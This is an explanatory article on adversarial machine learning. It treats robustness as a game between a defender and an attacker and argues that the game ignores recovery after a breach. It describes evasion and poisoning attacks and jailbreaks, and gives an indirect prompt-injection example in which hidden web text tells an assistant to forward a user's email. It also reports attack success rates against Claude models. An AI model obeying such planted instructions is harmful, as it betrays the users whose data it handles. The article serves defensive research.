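# Adversarial robustness as a game, and why the game leaves out recovery after failure

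## Attacks on learned models, and the difference between robustness and resilience

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them. Researchers often define robustness as a game in which a defender builds a model and an attacker tries to make it err. The defender wins if the errors stay below a tolerated level. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University objected that this game gives a defender no guidance after a successful attack, because the defender has already lost.

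### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam"; an intrusion detection system takes a record of network traffic and returns "normal" or "intrusion". Nobody writes such a function by hand. The developer collects a training set, meaning examples xᵢ together with their correct labels yᵢ, and a learning algorithm searches a family F of candidate functions for the one that fits the examples best. The measure of fit is the loss, ℓ(f(x), y), a number that is zero when the prediction is correct and normally positive when it is wrong. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the training problem as

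f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which means: pick the function with the smallest total loss on the training set. The simplest loss counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over many inputs is the error rate, so a filter that mislabels 20 emails in 1,000 has an error of 2%.

This procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the training inputs. If they do, and if the family F is not so flexible that the algorithm just memorises its examples, then a small training loss is a fair sign that later loss will also be small. An attacker has an incentive to violate this assumption. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) regard strengthening learning methods against such violations as the crux of the problem.

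The best-known attack on a learned model is the adversarial example, an input changed so that the model mislabels it, though it remains similar to the original. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

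Attacks on large language models use text. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on the model's outputs, for example to obtain instructions the model would otherwise refuse to give. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with trusted instructions. Suppose an assistant summarises web pages, and an attacker has hidden a line in one page telling the assistant to forward the user's email. The model receives the developer's instructions and the hidden line as one stretch of text, and may act on both. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, since the attacker controls a resource the model reads and never interacts with the model directly.

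Neither of these attacks depends on a small change to an existing input, and an open-ended answer has no single correct label. An evaluator can still score the attacks the same way, counting 1 for each attempt in which the model does something the developer has forbidden and 0 otherwise, then averaging over many attempts.

### Evasion and poisoning

Altering a stop sign is an evasion attack. The attacker changes the inputs a trained model receives in use, or "at test time", without changing the model. (Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" only for attacks on models that predict labels, and they categorize jailbreaks separately, but jailbreaks also target models already in use.) In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process to produce a bad model.

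Spam filters have suffered both evasion and poisoning. To evade a filter, a spammer disguises the words that give a message away, or adds words that are common in ordinary mail. To poison one, the spammer has to get messages into its training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores an email by the words in it. The attacker sends the victim emails that contain an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and starts to remove legitimate mail. In an experiment that began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, the attack was highly effective when the attacker supplied only a small percentage of the training set. The spammer benefits because a user who loses enough real mail will probably switch the filter off,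 and will then see the advertisements.

Theory also suggests that an attacker can poison a model by controlling a small share of its training data. Suppose the defender wants a classifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that, in general, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can prevent the learner from succeeding if β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that is a little under 4.8% of the examples. The attacker can also poison the data gradually. Huang and colleagues studied a detector of unusual network traffic and let an attacker add more junk traffic each week, with growth rates between 1% and 15% a week. Faster growth made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower growth took much longer to have that effect but was harder to notice.

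The game that Dai and colleagues criticise covers evasion alone. Its attacker touches nothing until the defender has finished training.

### Learning as a game

Here, a game specifies the players, the moves open to each, the order in which they move, what each knows when moving, and how the outcome is scored. Huang and colleagues begin from the familiar comparison of security with chess, where a player needs a good strategy and must also anticipate the opponent's reply. Unlike chess, this contest is unequal because the defender commits to a way of training before seeing any of the attacker's inputs, while the attacker can often study the trained model.

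Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Security researchers tend to assume a well-informed attacker. Barreno and colleagues do so in their 2010 paper because they would rather overestimate an attacker's capabilities than underestimate them.

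The game grew out of a classification. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes: whether the attacker influences training, whether hostile inputs go undetected or errors become so numerous that the system is unusable, and whether the attacker has a particular target or will accept any error. Four years later the group turned the axes into rules. Influence over training determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which errors are penalized.

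In the 2010 version for evasion, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for generating the inputs on which the classifier will be judged. Nature supplies the training data, H produces a classifier f from them, and the attacker's procedure, which may draw on both the data and f, produces an evaluation set E. The score is a total cost,

Σ C(x, f(x), y) over all (x, y) in E,

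where C puts a number on each combination of input, predicted label and true label. A missed intrusion can thus cost more than a false alarm, and a negative cost is a benefit. For simplicity Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that whatever the defender loses the attacker gains. The version for poisoning adds one more choice for the attacker, a procedure that shapes the training data. Both are one-shot games, in which each move happens once, although the paper also mentions briefly that the players could repeat them and add up the costs.

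The 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the earlier two, merged the two versions into a single game of four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses two attack procedures, one for the training data and one for the evaluation data, possibly with knowledge of H.
3. Learning: the defender obtains a training set, which the first procedure may have contaminated, and H produces a classifier f from it.
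4. Evaluation: the second procedure may contaminate the evaluation set, and the prediction f(x) is compared with the true label y for every data point.

In a pure evasion attack the first of the two procedures drops out and the attacker influences only step 4.

Suppose that a filter misses 2% of ordinary spam, and that a spammer raises the figure to 30% by respelling a few telltale words. The game ends at step 4 with that 30% miss rate, but the 2011 rules don't determine whether the defender has lost, because they set no error threshold. The defender simply wants good predictions whatever the attacker does, and the attacker wants poor ones. Dai and colleagues fix the largest error that the task can tolerate, and this threshold gives the game a winner and a loser. The 2011 game also leaves out time almost entirely. It covers a single batch of training, and periodic retraining appears only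 in a footnote.

### Robustness and resilience

Step 4 measures robustness, which here means how well a model performs while someone is attacking it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's risk management framework for AI, uses an international standard's definition of robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a ...". The chapter describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

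Recovery is also central to other official definitions of resilience. *Resilience Engineering* (2021), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it as "the capability to recover quickly from difficulties". NIST's glossary of computer-security terms lists about a dozen definitions from different documents. One requires an information system to recover its essential functions rapidly "after a successful attack", and another requires recovery within a time that suits the system's mission. Both presuppose that some attacks will succeed.

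These literatures use the terms inconsistently, which can easily mislead a reader who moves between them. Bishop, Carvalho and colleagues complained in *Resilience is more than availability* (2011) that information security researchers use resilience, robustness and survivability with shifting meanings. NIST's own chapter also applies "resilient" to systems that merely withstand unexpected events. According to a National Academies glossary, the word more often means, for computer systems, continuing to operate under attack, perhaps in a degraded state. Even the Berkeley group wrote in 2010 of evaluating a system's "resilience" against classes of attack, when they seem to have meant robustness in NIST's sense.

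Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, treat robustness as one part of the broader capability of resilience. They call a system robust if it tolerates a disturbance without changing its decisions or configuration, and recoverable if it returns to the intended level of performance after falling below the minimum acceptable level. Their subject is radio networks, but the distinction also applies fairly well to classifiers. A model can be robust without anyone changing it after deployment, but recovering from a successful attack usually requires someone to retrain the model, replace it, or put a new check in front of it.

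A more robust system can also make more errors over time than a less robust one that recovers quickly. For example, two spam filters might each have an error rate of 2% before a new trick works on both. The first filter's error rate rises to 10% and stays there for a year. The second's jumps to 40%, but its operators bring it back to 2% after one day. The first filter is more robust on the day of the attack. Over the year, with the same volume of mail every day, it makes about 77 times as many extra errors as the second (8 percentage points for 365 days, against 38 points for one). An evaluation on the first day alone would rank the first filter higher and miss the second's recovery. Whether the second filter is better overall depends on how much harm a day at 40% error does, which may be only a nuisance for spam but could be fatal for software that reads road signs.

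A breach is a successful attack on a deployed model that pushes its error above what the task can tolerate. Defenders have good reason to expect breaches. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those on which modern cryptography often relies. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may undo them. Defenders can also learn from attacks. The Berkeley group remarked in 2006 that detecting an attack yields information about the adversary's capabilities, which may help in reformulating the defence. Dai and colleagues want researchers to make that kind of updating and recovery a goal in its own right, which they call adversarial resilience. They object that the robustness game doesn't address what a defender should do after a breach.

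## The robustness game and its error thresholds, step by step

Dai and colleagues adapted their game from Huang and colleagues' 2011 game, and they call the setting single-attack robustness. As in the earlier game, each player makes one move. Dai and colleagues add an explicit limit that both players know on what the attacker may change, and they set two error thresholds, one for altered inputs and one for unaltered inputs.

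### The five steps

The limit on the attacker is the attack space T. For each input x, T(x) is the set of all altered inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x. Research on images most often defines it by a distance, for example

T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5},

which means every image x′ whose ℓ2 distance from x is at most 0.5. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images, taken number by number. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could change one of those numbers by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attack space thus has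 a type, here ℓ2, and a strength, here 0.5. The ℓ∞ type caps the change to each number separately, and a patch attack allows any change at all inside a small region of the image.

Two more symbols are needed. D is the distribution from which pairs of an input x and its true label y come, and H is the set of models that the defender could end up with, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The game then has five steps:

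1. The defender, who knows T, chooses a defence algorithm A_T, which turns training data into a model in H.
2. The attacker chooses an attack procedure P̃_T, which takes an input, its true label and a model, and returns an altered input within T(x). The attacker may use knowledge of A_T in making this choice.
3. Before deployment, the defender runs the algorithm on the training set and obtains the model M = A_T(D_train).
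4. After deployment, M receives the altered input P̃_T(x, y, M) for each test pair (x, y), and a loss function ℓ compares its answer with y.
5. The defender wins if, with high probability, M meets both of these conditions:

E[ℓ(M(P̃_T(x, y, M)), y)] ≤ δ_r

E[ℓ(M(x), y)] ≤ δ_c

E stands for the average over pairs from D. If the loss counts wrong labels, the first average is the robust error, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the attacker has altered them. The second is the clean error, the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. The thresholds δ_r and δ_c are the largest robust and clean errors that the task can tolerate. Dai and colleagues don't spell out "with high probability", but the natural reading is that training involves chance, so a defence algorithm should produce a winning model on almost every run.

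The clean threshold matters only when it is stricter than the robust threshold. Normally x lies in T(x), so an attacker may leave an input unchanged, and the robust error under the worst permitted attack is never below the clean error. A model that meets δ_r = 0.35 against that attack therefore has a clean error of at most 35%. Setting δ_c = 0.10 would require a lower clean error than that, while δ_c = 0.40 would add no requirement.

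In effect, the attacker moves after the defender has finished. The attacker chooses a procedure in step 2, before the model exists, but the procedure takes the model M as an input and can compute a different change for each model.

### The worst-case attack and the search for it

The attacker would like to submit the most damaging input that T(x) contains. Dai and colleagues write this ideal attack as

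P_T(x, y, M) = arg max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y),

where "arg max" means the x′ at which the loss is largest. For a large neural network, finding it exactly is usually infeasible. There are far too many permitted images to try them all, and the loss rises and falls across them in no simple pattern. The attacker therefore searches, and the tilde in P̃_T marks the search procedure as an approximation to P_T.

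A common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near x and computes the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves back to the nearest permitted image if the step leaves T(x), and repeats, perhaps ten or twenty times.

Step 5 counts only the errors that the attacker's procedure causes. On each input, the procedure does at most as much damage as the ideal attack, so the measured robust error is never higher than the worst-case error. Suppose permitted changes could fool a model on 60% of its test images, but a weak search finds them for only 25%. With δ_r = 0.30, the defender wins. A search that found them all would raise the measured error to 60%, and the defender would lose with the same model.

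A search can be weak because it stops too early or because it maximises the wrong quantity. The error count jumps from 0 to 1 where the label changes and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't guide the search. Attackers therefore usually maximise a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed a case in which maximising the cross-entropy misses a successful attack. In a version with ten classes, one permitted change to a photograph of a ship leads the model to give "ship" a probability of 11%, one other class 9%, and the remaining eight classes 10% each. Another change leads it to give "ship" 49% and "frog" 51%. Only the second change produces a wrong label. The cross-entropy is about 2.21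 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it will choose the first and conclude that the attack has failed.

Robey and colleagues recommend that the attacker instead take each wrong class in turn and maximise its margin, which is its score minus the score of the correct class. An input is misclassified exactly when one of these margins is positive. They proved that if the largest margin within T(x) is zero or below, no adversarial example exists for x. The proof assumes that the attacker has found the true maximum, which a gradient search can miss.

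Some evidence suggests that PGD does better in practice than one might fear. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. They also measured cross-entropy loss, so the clustering doesn't answer Robey and colleagues' objection.

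### Two defences in the terms of the game

To fit existing defences into the definition, Dai and colleagues split the defence algorithm into two parts, A = A_test ∘ A_train. A_train turns data into a model. At test time, A_test takes that model and returns another, possibly with a wrapper around it. The attacker faces this second model, M.

In adversarial training, all the work happens in the training part, and the test-time part returns the model unchanged. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

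min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the training loss, and S for the set of permitted changes, so that x + δ ranges over T(x). The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change to a given image that most increases the current network's loss. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a weak search does harm here too, because it trains the network against milder changes than the ones it will meet.

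The min-max problem differs from the game in three ways. Its goal is the lowest robust loss the defender can reach, whereas the game only requires a robust error below δ_r. It has no separate term for clean error. And the training loss is a substitute such as cross-entropy, while the final score is normally a count of errors. Robey and colleagues justify using this substitute for the defender: suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it lowers that bound. But it is a poor objective for an attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

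Randomized smoothing relies more on the test-time part. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on images with added Gaussian noise (random noise from a bell-shaped distribution), and the test-time part adds fresh noise to every input before classifying it. Dai and colleagues write this as a single noisy input, M(x + ε). But *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the published method as classifying many noisy copies of the input, 100 in the original work, and returning the majority vote, or abstaining if the vote is too close.

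The vote makes a guarantee possible. If one class wins by a wide enough margin under noise, a small shift of the image can't overturn the result, and a theorem gives the radius within which this holds. The certified error is the share of test inputs for which the method can't guarantee the right label throughout T(x). It is an upper bound on the robust error, so a defender whose certified error is below δ_r has met the robust condition whatever procedure the attacker chooses, apart from a small chance of error from sampling the noise. The error under a particular attack, such as PGD, is only a lower bound, so a defender who survives that attack may still lose to a stronger one.

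### A worked example

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They used the attack space above, ℓ2 changes of radius 0.5. They trained the model adversarially with ten PGD steps per image and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks. The model correctly labelled 91.17% of the test images when they were unaltered and 69.70% after the attack. Its clean error is 8.83% (883 of the 10,000 test images), and its robust error is 30.30% (3,030 images).

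Suppose the task tolerates a clean error of 10% (δ_c = 0.10) and a robust error of 35% (δ_r = 0.35). Both conditions then hold, and the defender wins. If the task tolerates a robust error of only 25% (δ_r = 0.25), the defender loses with the same model. The result covers only ℓ2 changes within the radius, and the model does far worse against some other types of change.

A threshold of 0.30 would leave the outcome in doubt. The definition uses the average error over the whole distribution, and 10,000 test images estimate that average only to within about 0.9 percentage points. In a second set of experiments, Dai and Cianfarani's group trained a model in the same way but tested it with only two of AutoAttack's attacks. It reached 70.02% robust accuracy, an error of 29.98%. With δ_r = 0.30, this model would have won and the first one lost, though the difference could come from chance in training,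 the lighter test, or both.

The paper also includes a model that loses because of its clean error. The researchers added a term to the training loss that penalises the network when an attack moves its output scores far from their original values. Robust accuracy hardly changed, at 69.84%, but clean accuracy fell to 89.43%. The clean error was therefore 10.57%, which is above δ_c = 0.10, so the defender loses. The extra term was meant largely to help against attacks outside T, and the single-attack game gives no credit for that.

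### What the game gets right

Before researchers took the attacker's knowledge seriously, defences often looked strong because the attacks were not designed to counter them. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2018 defence that transformed each input at random before classifying it. It withstood the best attacks of its day but failed once other researchers built the same transformations into their search. In the game, the attacker's procedure may use both the defence algorithm and the finished model, so a defence cannot win this way against an attacker who plays well.

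The attacker also looks for the worst permitted change to each photograph separately, and the defender has to allow for all of these changes. Random noise of the permitted size is a much milder test, because it seldom points in the direction that would change the label.

Together, the two thresholds show the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. When Dai and Cianfarani's group trained the same kind of network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 per number, which permits larger changes overall, its clean accuracy was 85.53% and its robust accuracy against those changes was about 51%. A defender who needs a clean error below 10% could not have used it. Without δ_c, the scoring would not distinguish a model that was accurate in ordinary use from one that had lost some of that accuracy in becoming robust.

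Other people can also refute a claim made in these terms, which they could not do with a vague promise that a model is "hard to fool". Anyone who has an altered image can measure its distance from the original and see whether the change was permitted. In the example, the claim of at most 35% robust error fails on the test set as soon as someone finds working changes for 471 more images, bringing the total to 3,501. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracies of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks, then published their code and challenged others to find stronger ones.

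### Who chooses the thresholds

Dai and colleagues describe δ_r and δ_c as errors "which can be tolerated for the task", and leave others to set the values. This is reasonable in a general definition, but the choice can change who wins. In the example, lowering δ_r from 0.35 to 0.25 reversed the result. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the test can therefore make almost any model win.

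The right error threshold depends partly on how often attacks happen, which is not part of the game. Robust error is the error when the attacker alters every input. If an attacker alters only one input in a thousand, the example model's overall error is about 8.85%, barely above its clean error. A photo-sorting service might accept this. A system that checks faces at a locked door may still need a low robust error, because one successful attack could let an intruder in.

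A threshold also ignores how far the error is above or below it. With δ_r = 0.35, a robust error of 36% counts as the same defeat as one of 90%. The earlier Berkeley games added up costs and had no winner, so they kept these distinctions.

### Averages over inputs

Both thresholds apply to averages, so they don't show how errors are distributed across classes. A robust error of 30.30% on CIFAR-10 could mean that failures are spread evenly over all ten classes, or that an attacker can disguise all 3,000 images in three classes and almost no others. If the system existed to detect one of those three classes, it would be useless under attack, but the defender would still win the game.

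Anthropic published a real example in July 2026, when it reported how its language model Claude Opus 5 performed against prompt injection. In these tests, the scenario is the input and the attacker's hidden text is the alteration. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it answered, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded. Although these averages are nearly equal, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes occurred in 1 of the 14 scenarios.

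The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a filter on incoming material for Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may be noise. These figures are also lower bounds in the sense described earlier, because Anthropic's attacker had practised on previous models and not on the ones under test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reported.

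### Repeated tries

The game scores one answer per test input. This is enough for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, because submitting an altered image again changes nothing. If the model's outputs are random, retrying can help the attacker. For an attack that succeeds with probability 1% on each independent try, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and about an 87% chance in 200.

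Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. An attacker with no skill or knowledge of the model needs only patience and the ability to see whether the last try worked. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 against a version that used the same noise patterns every time. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. The random version did worse at every setting they tested, including the usual 100 copies per vote.

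Using fixed noise instead of random noise is an obvious remedy, and for smoothing it appears to sacrifice almost no robustness. With about five or more copies per vote, the fixed and random versions were equally robust to PGD. For another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, robust accuracy was 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the protection survived, but the drop could easily decide a game whose threshold lies between those two results.

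Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an attacker who rewords a prompt gets something like a fresh draw even if the developer fixes the randomness. But real tries are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan showing that strong attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries, and 63% within a hundred. Independent tries with the same chance each time would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The gap is probably there because the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few tries, and further attempts on the hard ones achieve little. In the extreme case, an average of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed on one target in a hundred and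 never on the rest, so a hundred tries per target would succeed no more often than one.

The error rate for a single try is therefore not enough to work out what a persistent attacker can do. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent tries below 1%, a defender needs to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per try, which is a hundred times stricter than the 1% threshold in the one-shot game.

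## Why the game says nothing after the defender loses

An attacker may one day push a deployed model's error above the threshold, however strict it is. In the single-attack game, the defender has lost as soon as the robust error passes δ_r, and Dai and colleagues remark that the only next step would be to "restart the game and choose a different defense algorithm". Under this definition, a defender who recovers in a day does no better than one who takes a year or never recovers. Dai and colleagues conclude that a defence should come with a method for updating the deployed model quickly when new attacks appear.

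They say the game leaves out recovery mainly because the model stays fixed after deployment. Three other features contribute: the game has no clock, the defender learns nothing from the attack and has no move after it, and the only outcomes are a win or a loss.

### A model that never changes

Every test input in the game goes to the same model M. Developers have a good reason to keep a model fixed. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explained that training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. A developer could test a finished model thoroughly and then freeze it, but nobody could yet verify in advance that a training algorithm would keep producing good updates indefinitely.

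If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, an attacker who finds one mistake can keep using it. Goodfellow gives the example of such a classifier with an error rate of 2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The attacker submits unaltered test images until the model gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then keeps resubmitting that image. Over 10,000 submissions the model makes about 9,951 mistakes, an error rate of 99.51%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the model would need an error rate of about 0.01% on ordinary images. Even then, the rate under attack would rise with further submissions, as it approaches 100% for any such classifier that makes mistakes at all.

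The game's averages don't reflect an attacker's ability to reuse a successful input, because they are taken over inputs drawn independently from D. The clean error of Goodfellow's classifier is still 2%. Unlike in the Nag Factor case, where randomness helped the attacker, here the attacker benefits from the classifier's consistency, since an input that fools it once will fool it every time. How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a faked image past a detector can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes, then spread it widely. Someone trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failure, unless they can buy a copy of the system and practise on it at home.

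Replacing the model would stop such a run of errors, provided the new model didn't make the same mistake. A defender whose model updated itself during use would get no credit for any improvement, because the definition treats M as a function of the current input alone, and the inputs in the average have no order.

### No clock and no later move

The single-attack game can't represent recovery because recovery takes time and the game doesn't model time. Dai and Cianfarani's group describe an organisation that trains a model against the attacks it knows and deploys it at time 0. At a later time t₁, a research group publishes a new type of attack that works on the model. Attackers can exploit the weakness until the organisation updates the model, so the harm depends on how long the update takes. In the game, both players know T from the start, T never changes, and there is no record of when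 errors occur, so an hour at 40% error gives the same result as a year at 40% error.

To model recovery, the game would need to include time, give the defender something to react to, and let the defender react. The game uses the attack's outcome only to compute the score. Computing that score also requires the true label of every altered input, which the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't have.

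The missing information would be valuable, for reasons Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* when they discuss who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the defender can train on samples from it to handle them better. If the attacker moves second and can use the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn from. Papers on defences generally had the defender move first, but Gilmer and colleagues thought many of them were unclear about the rules. Several proposed detectors of adversarial examples failed once attackers took them into account, a cycle that clearer rules might have prevented.

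A breach briefly reverses the order of play, letting the defender respond to the attacker. The attacker has committed to particular altered inputs, and a defender who notices them can train a new model on them. This advantage lasts only until the attacker adapts to the new model. The defender can't use it in the single-attack game, which ends after the attack.

### Winning, losing and graded scores

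The threshold ignores the size of a defeat, so a defender with δ_r = 0.35 gains nothing by cutting its robust error from 90% to 45%. Scoring the defender by the size of the loss instead would reward that improvement, but older games scored this way and still gave the defender no way to recover.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets up a game between a spam filter and a spammer. In one version, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added to disguise it. On a collection of 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. It blocked two legitimate messages in each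 case, so its average score per message fell from about 0.93 to 0.66. A filter built to anticipate the spammer's best strategy missed 93 spam messages, blocked no legitimate ones and scored about 0.94.

The drop from 0.93 to 0.66 measures how bad the failure was, which a win-or-lose result would not, but it doesn't show how long the failure lasted or whether anyone repaired it. The 2010 game of Barreno and colleagues has the same limitation. Its total cost is a sum over the errors of a single classifier, so a longer deployment only adds more terms. If a filter misses 481 messages a day at a cost of 1 each, the total after ten days is 4,810, and the defender has no move on day two that would stop it from growing. With a graded score, the model is still fixed, and the game still has no measure of time and no later move for the defender.

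### Breaches inside and outside the attack space

The objection also treats the discovery of a new attack and the defender's loss as the same event. Dai and colleagues ask what to do when someone discovers a new attack, and answer that the defender loses once the error passes δ_r. But a new type of attack usually lies outside T, and the defender can't lose to such an attack because the game counts only attacks inside T.

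The ℓ2-trained model from the worked example, which wins with δ_c = 0.10 and δ_r = 0.35, shows how much the two events can differ. Dai and Cianfarani's group also tested it against StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts parts of an image slightly instead of changing the brightness or colour of each pixel. Accuracy fell to 2.08%, but the model still wins the ℓ2 game. On more than 67% of the test images, StAdv succeeded and the ℓ2 attacks failed.

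The version of the model trained with an extra penalty kept 48.23% accuracy under StAdv, but it loses because its clean error of 10.57% exceeds δ_c = 0.10. The other model wins at these thresholds even though StAdv defeats it almost completely. Raising δ_c to 0.11 would let both models win, but the result would still not reflect the 46-point difference in their accuracy under StAdv.

Attacks outside T can be ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copies. Viewers will put up with cropping, or with a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. These changes far exceed an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attacker in Goodfellow's example breaks a different rule by choosing x, which the game doesn't allow. The image they keep resubmitting is unaltered, so it lies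 in T(x).

A breach inside T typically begins with the defender wrongly concluding that they have won. The mistake is discovered when someone finds a better search procedure than the one in the defender's test. The defender knows the type and strength of the attack, since T specifies both, and can train against the stronger search. They may also find that no model in H meets both thresholds. After a breach from outside T, the defender first has to work out what the attacker can do, and may not be able to write it down as a formula.

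Dai and colleagues' complaint that a defender who has lost gets no further guidance therefore applies only to a breach inside T. When the attack comes from outside T, a defender who relied on the game's result would see no reason to act, which seems worse. Most of their own examples of events after deployment are of this second kind: a research group publishes a new attack space, or an adversary or the company's security team discovers a new vulnerability. Letting both players move again with the same T would not help in these cases. The definitions that Dai and colleagues propose let the set of known attack spaces grow over time.

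### Whether a restart counts as recovery

One could reply that restarting the game is a form of recovery. The operator adds the new attack to T, chooses a new defence algorithm, and trains and deploys a new model. If that model meets both thresholds, the error is back below the level the task tolerates.

A restarted game can keep the old training data and thresholds, and its attack space T can reflect what the defender has learned about the attack. The new algorithm may start from the old model's parameters. T can also be the union of the old and new attack spaces, in which case the new model has to withstand StAdv without losing its protection against ℓ2 changes.

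But the defender makes all these choices between games, where no rules apply. A restart after a year counts the same as one after a day. The rules don't cover the time before a restart, when the operator has to decide whether to leave the breached model running, withdraw it, or send suspicious inputs to a person. They also don't require the new T to include the old one. When Dai and Cianfarani's group trained the ℓ2 model further on StAdv alone, its accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.08% to 54.50%, but its accuracy under ℓ2 attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. A restarted game with only StAdv in T would measure only the improvement.

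Repeated restarts can even produce a cycle. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds between their filter and a spammer who could only add words. After each round, they fitted a new model to that round's emails alone, so it kept nothing learned from earlier rounds. The spammer then used the new model to pick words that made a message look legitimate. Once spam was full of those words, the next model stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email, and the spammer dropped them. A round later they made messages look legitimate again, so the spammer went back to them. The filter's average score alternated between two values and never settled, though it was still better than an ordinary filter's in every round.

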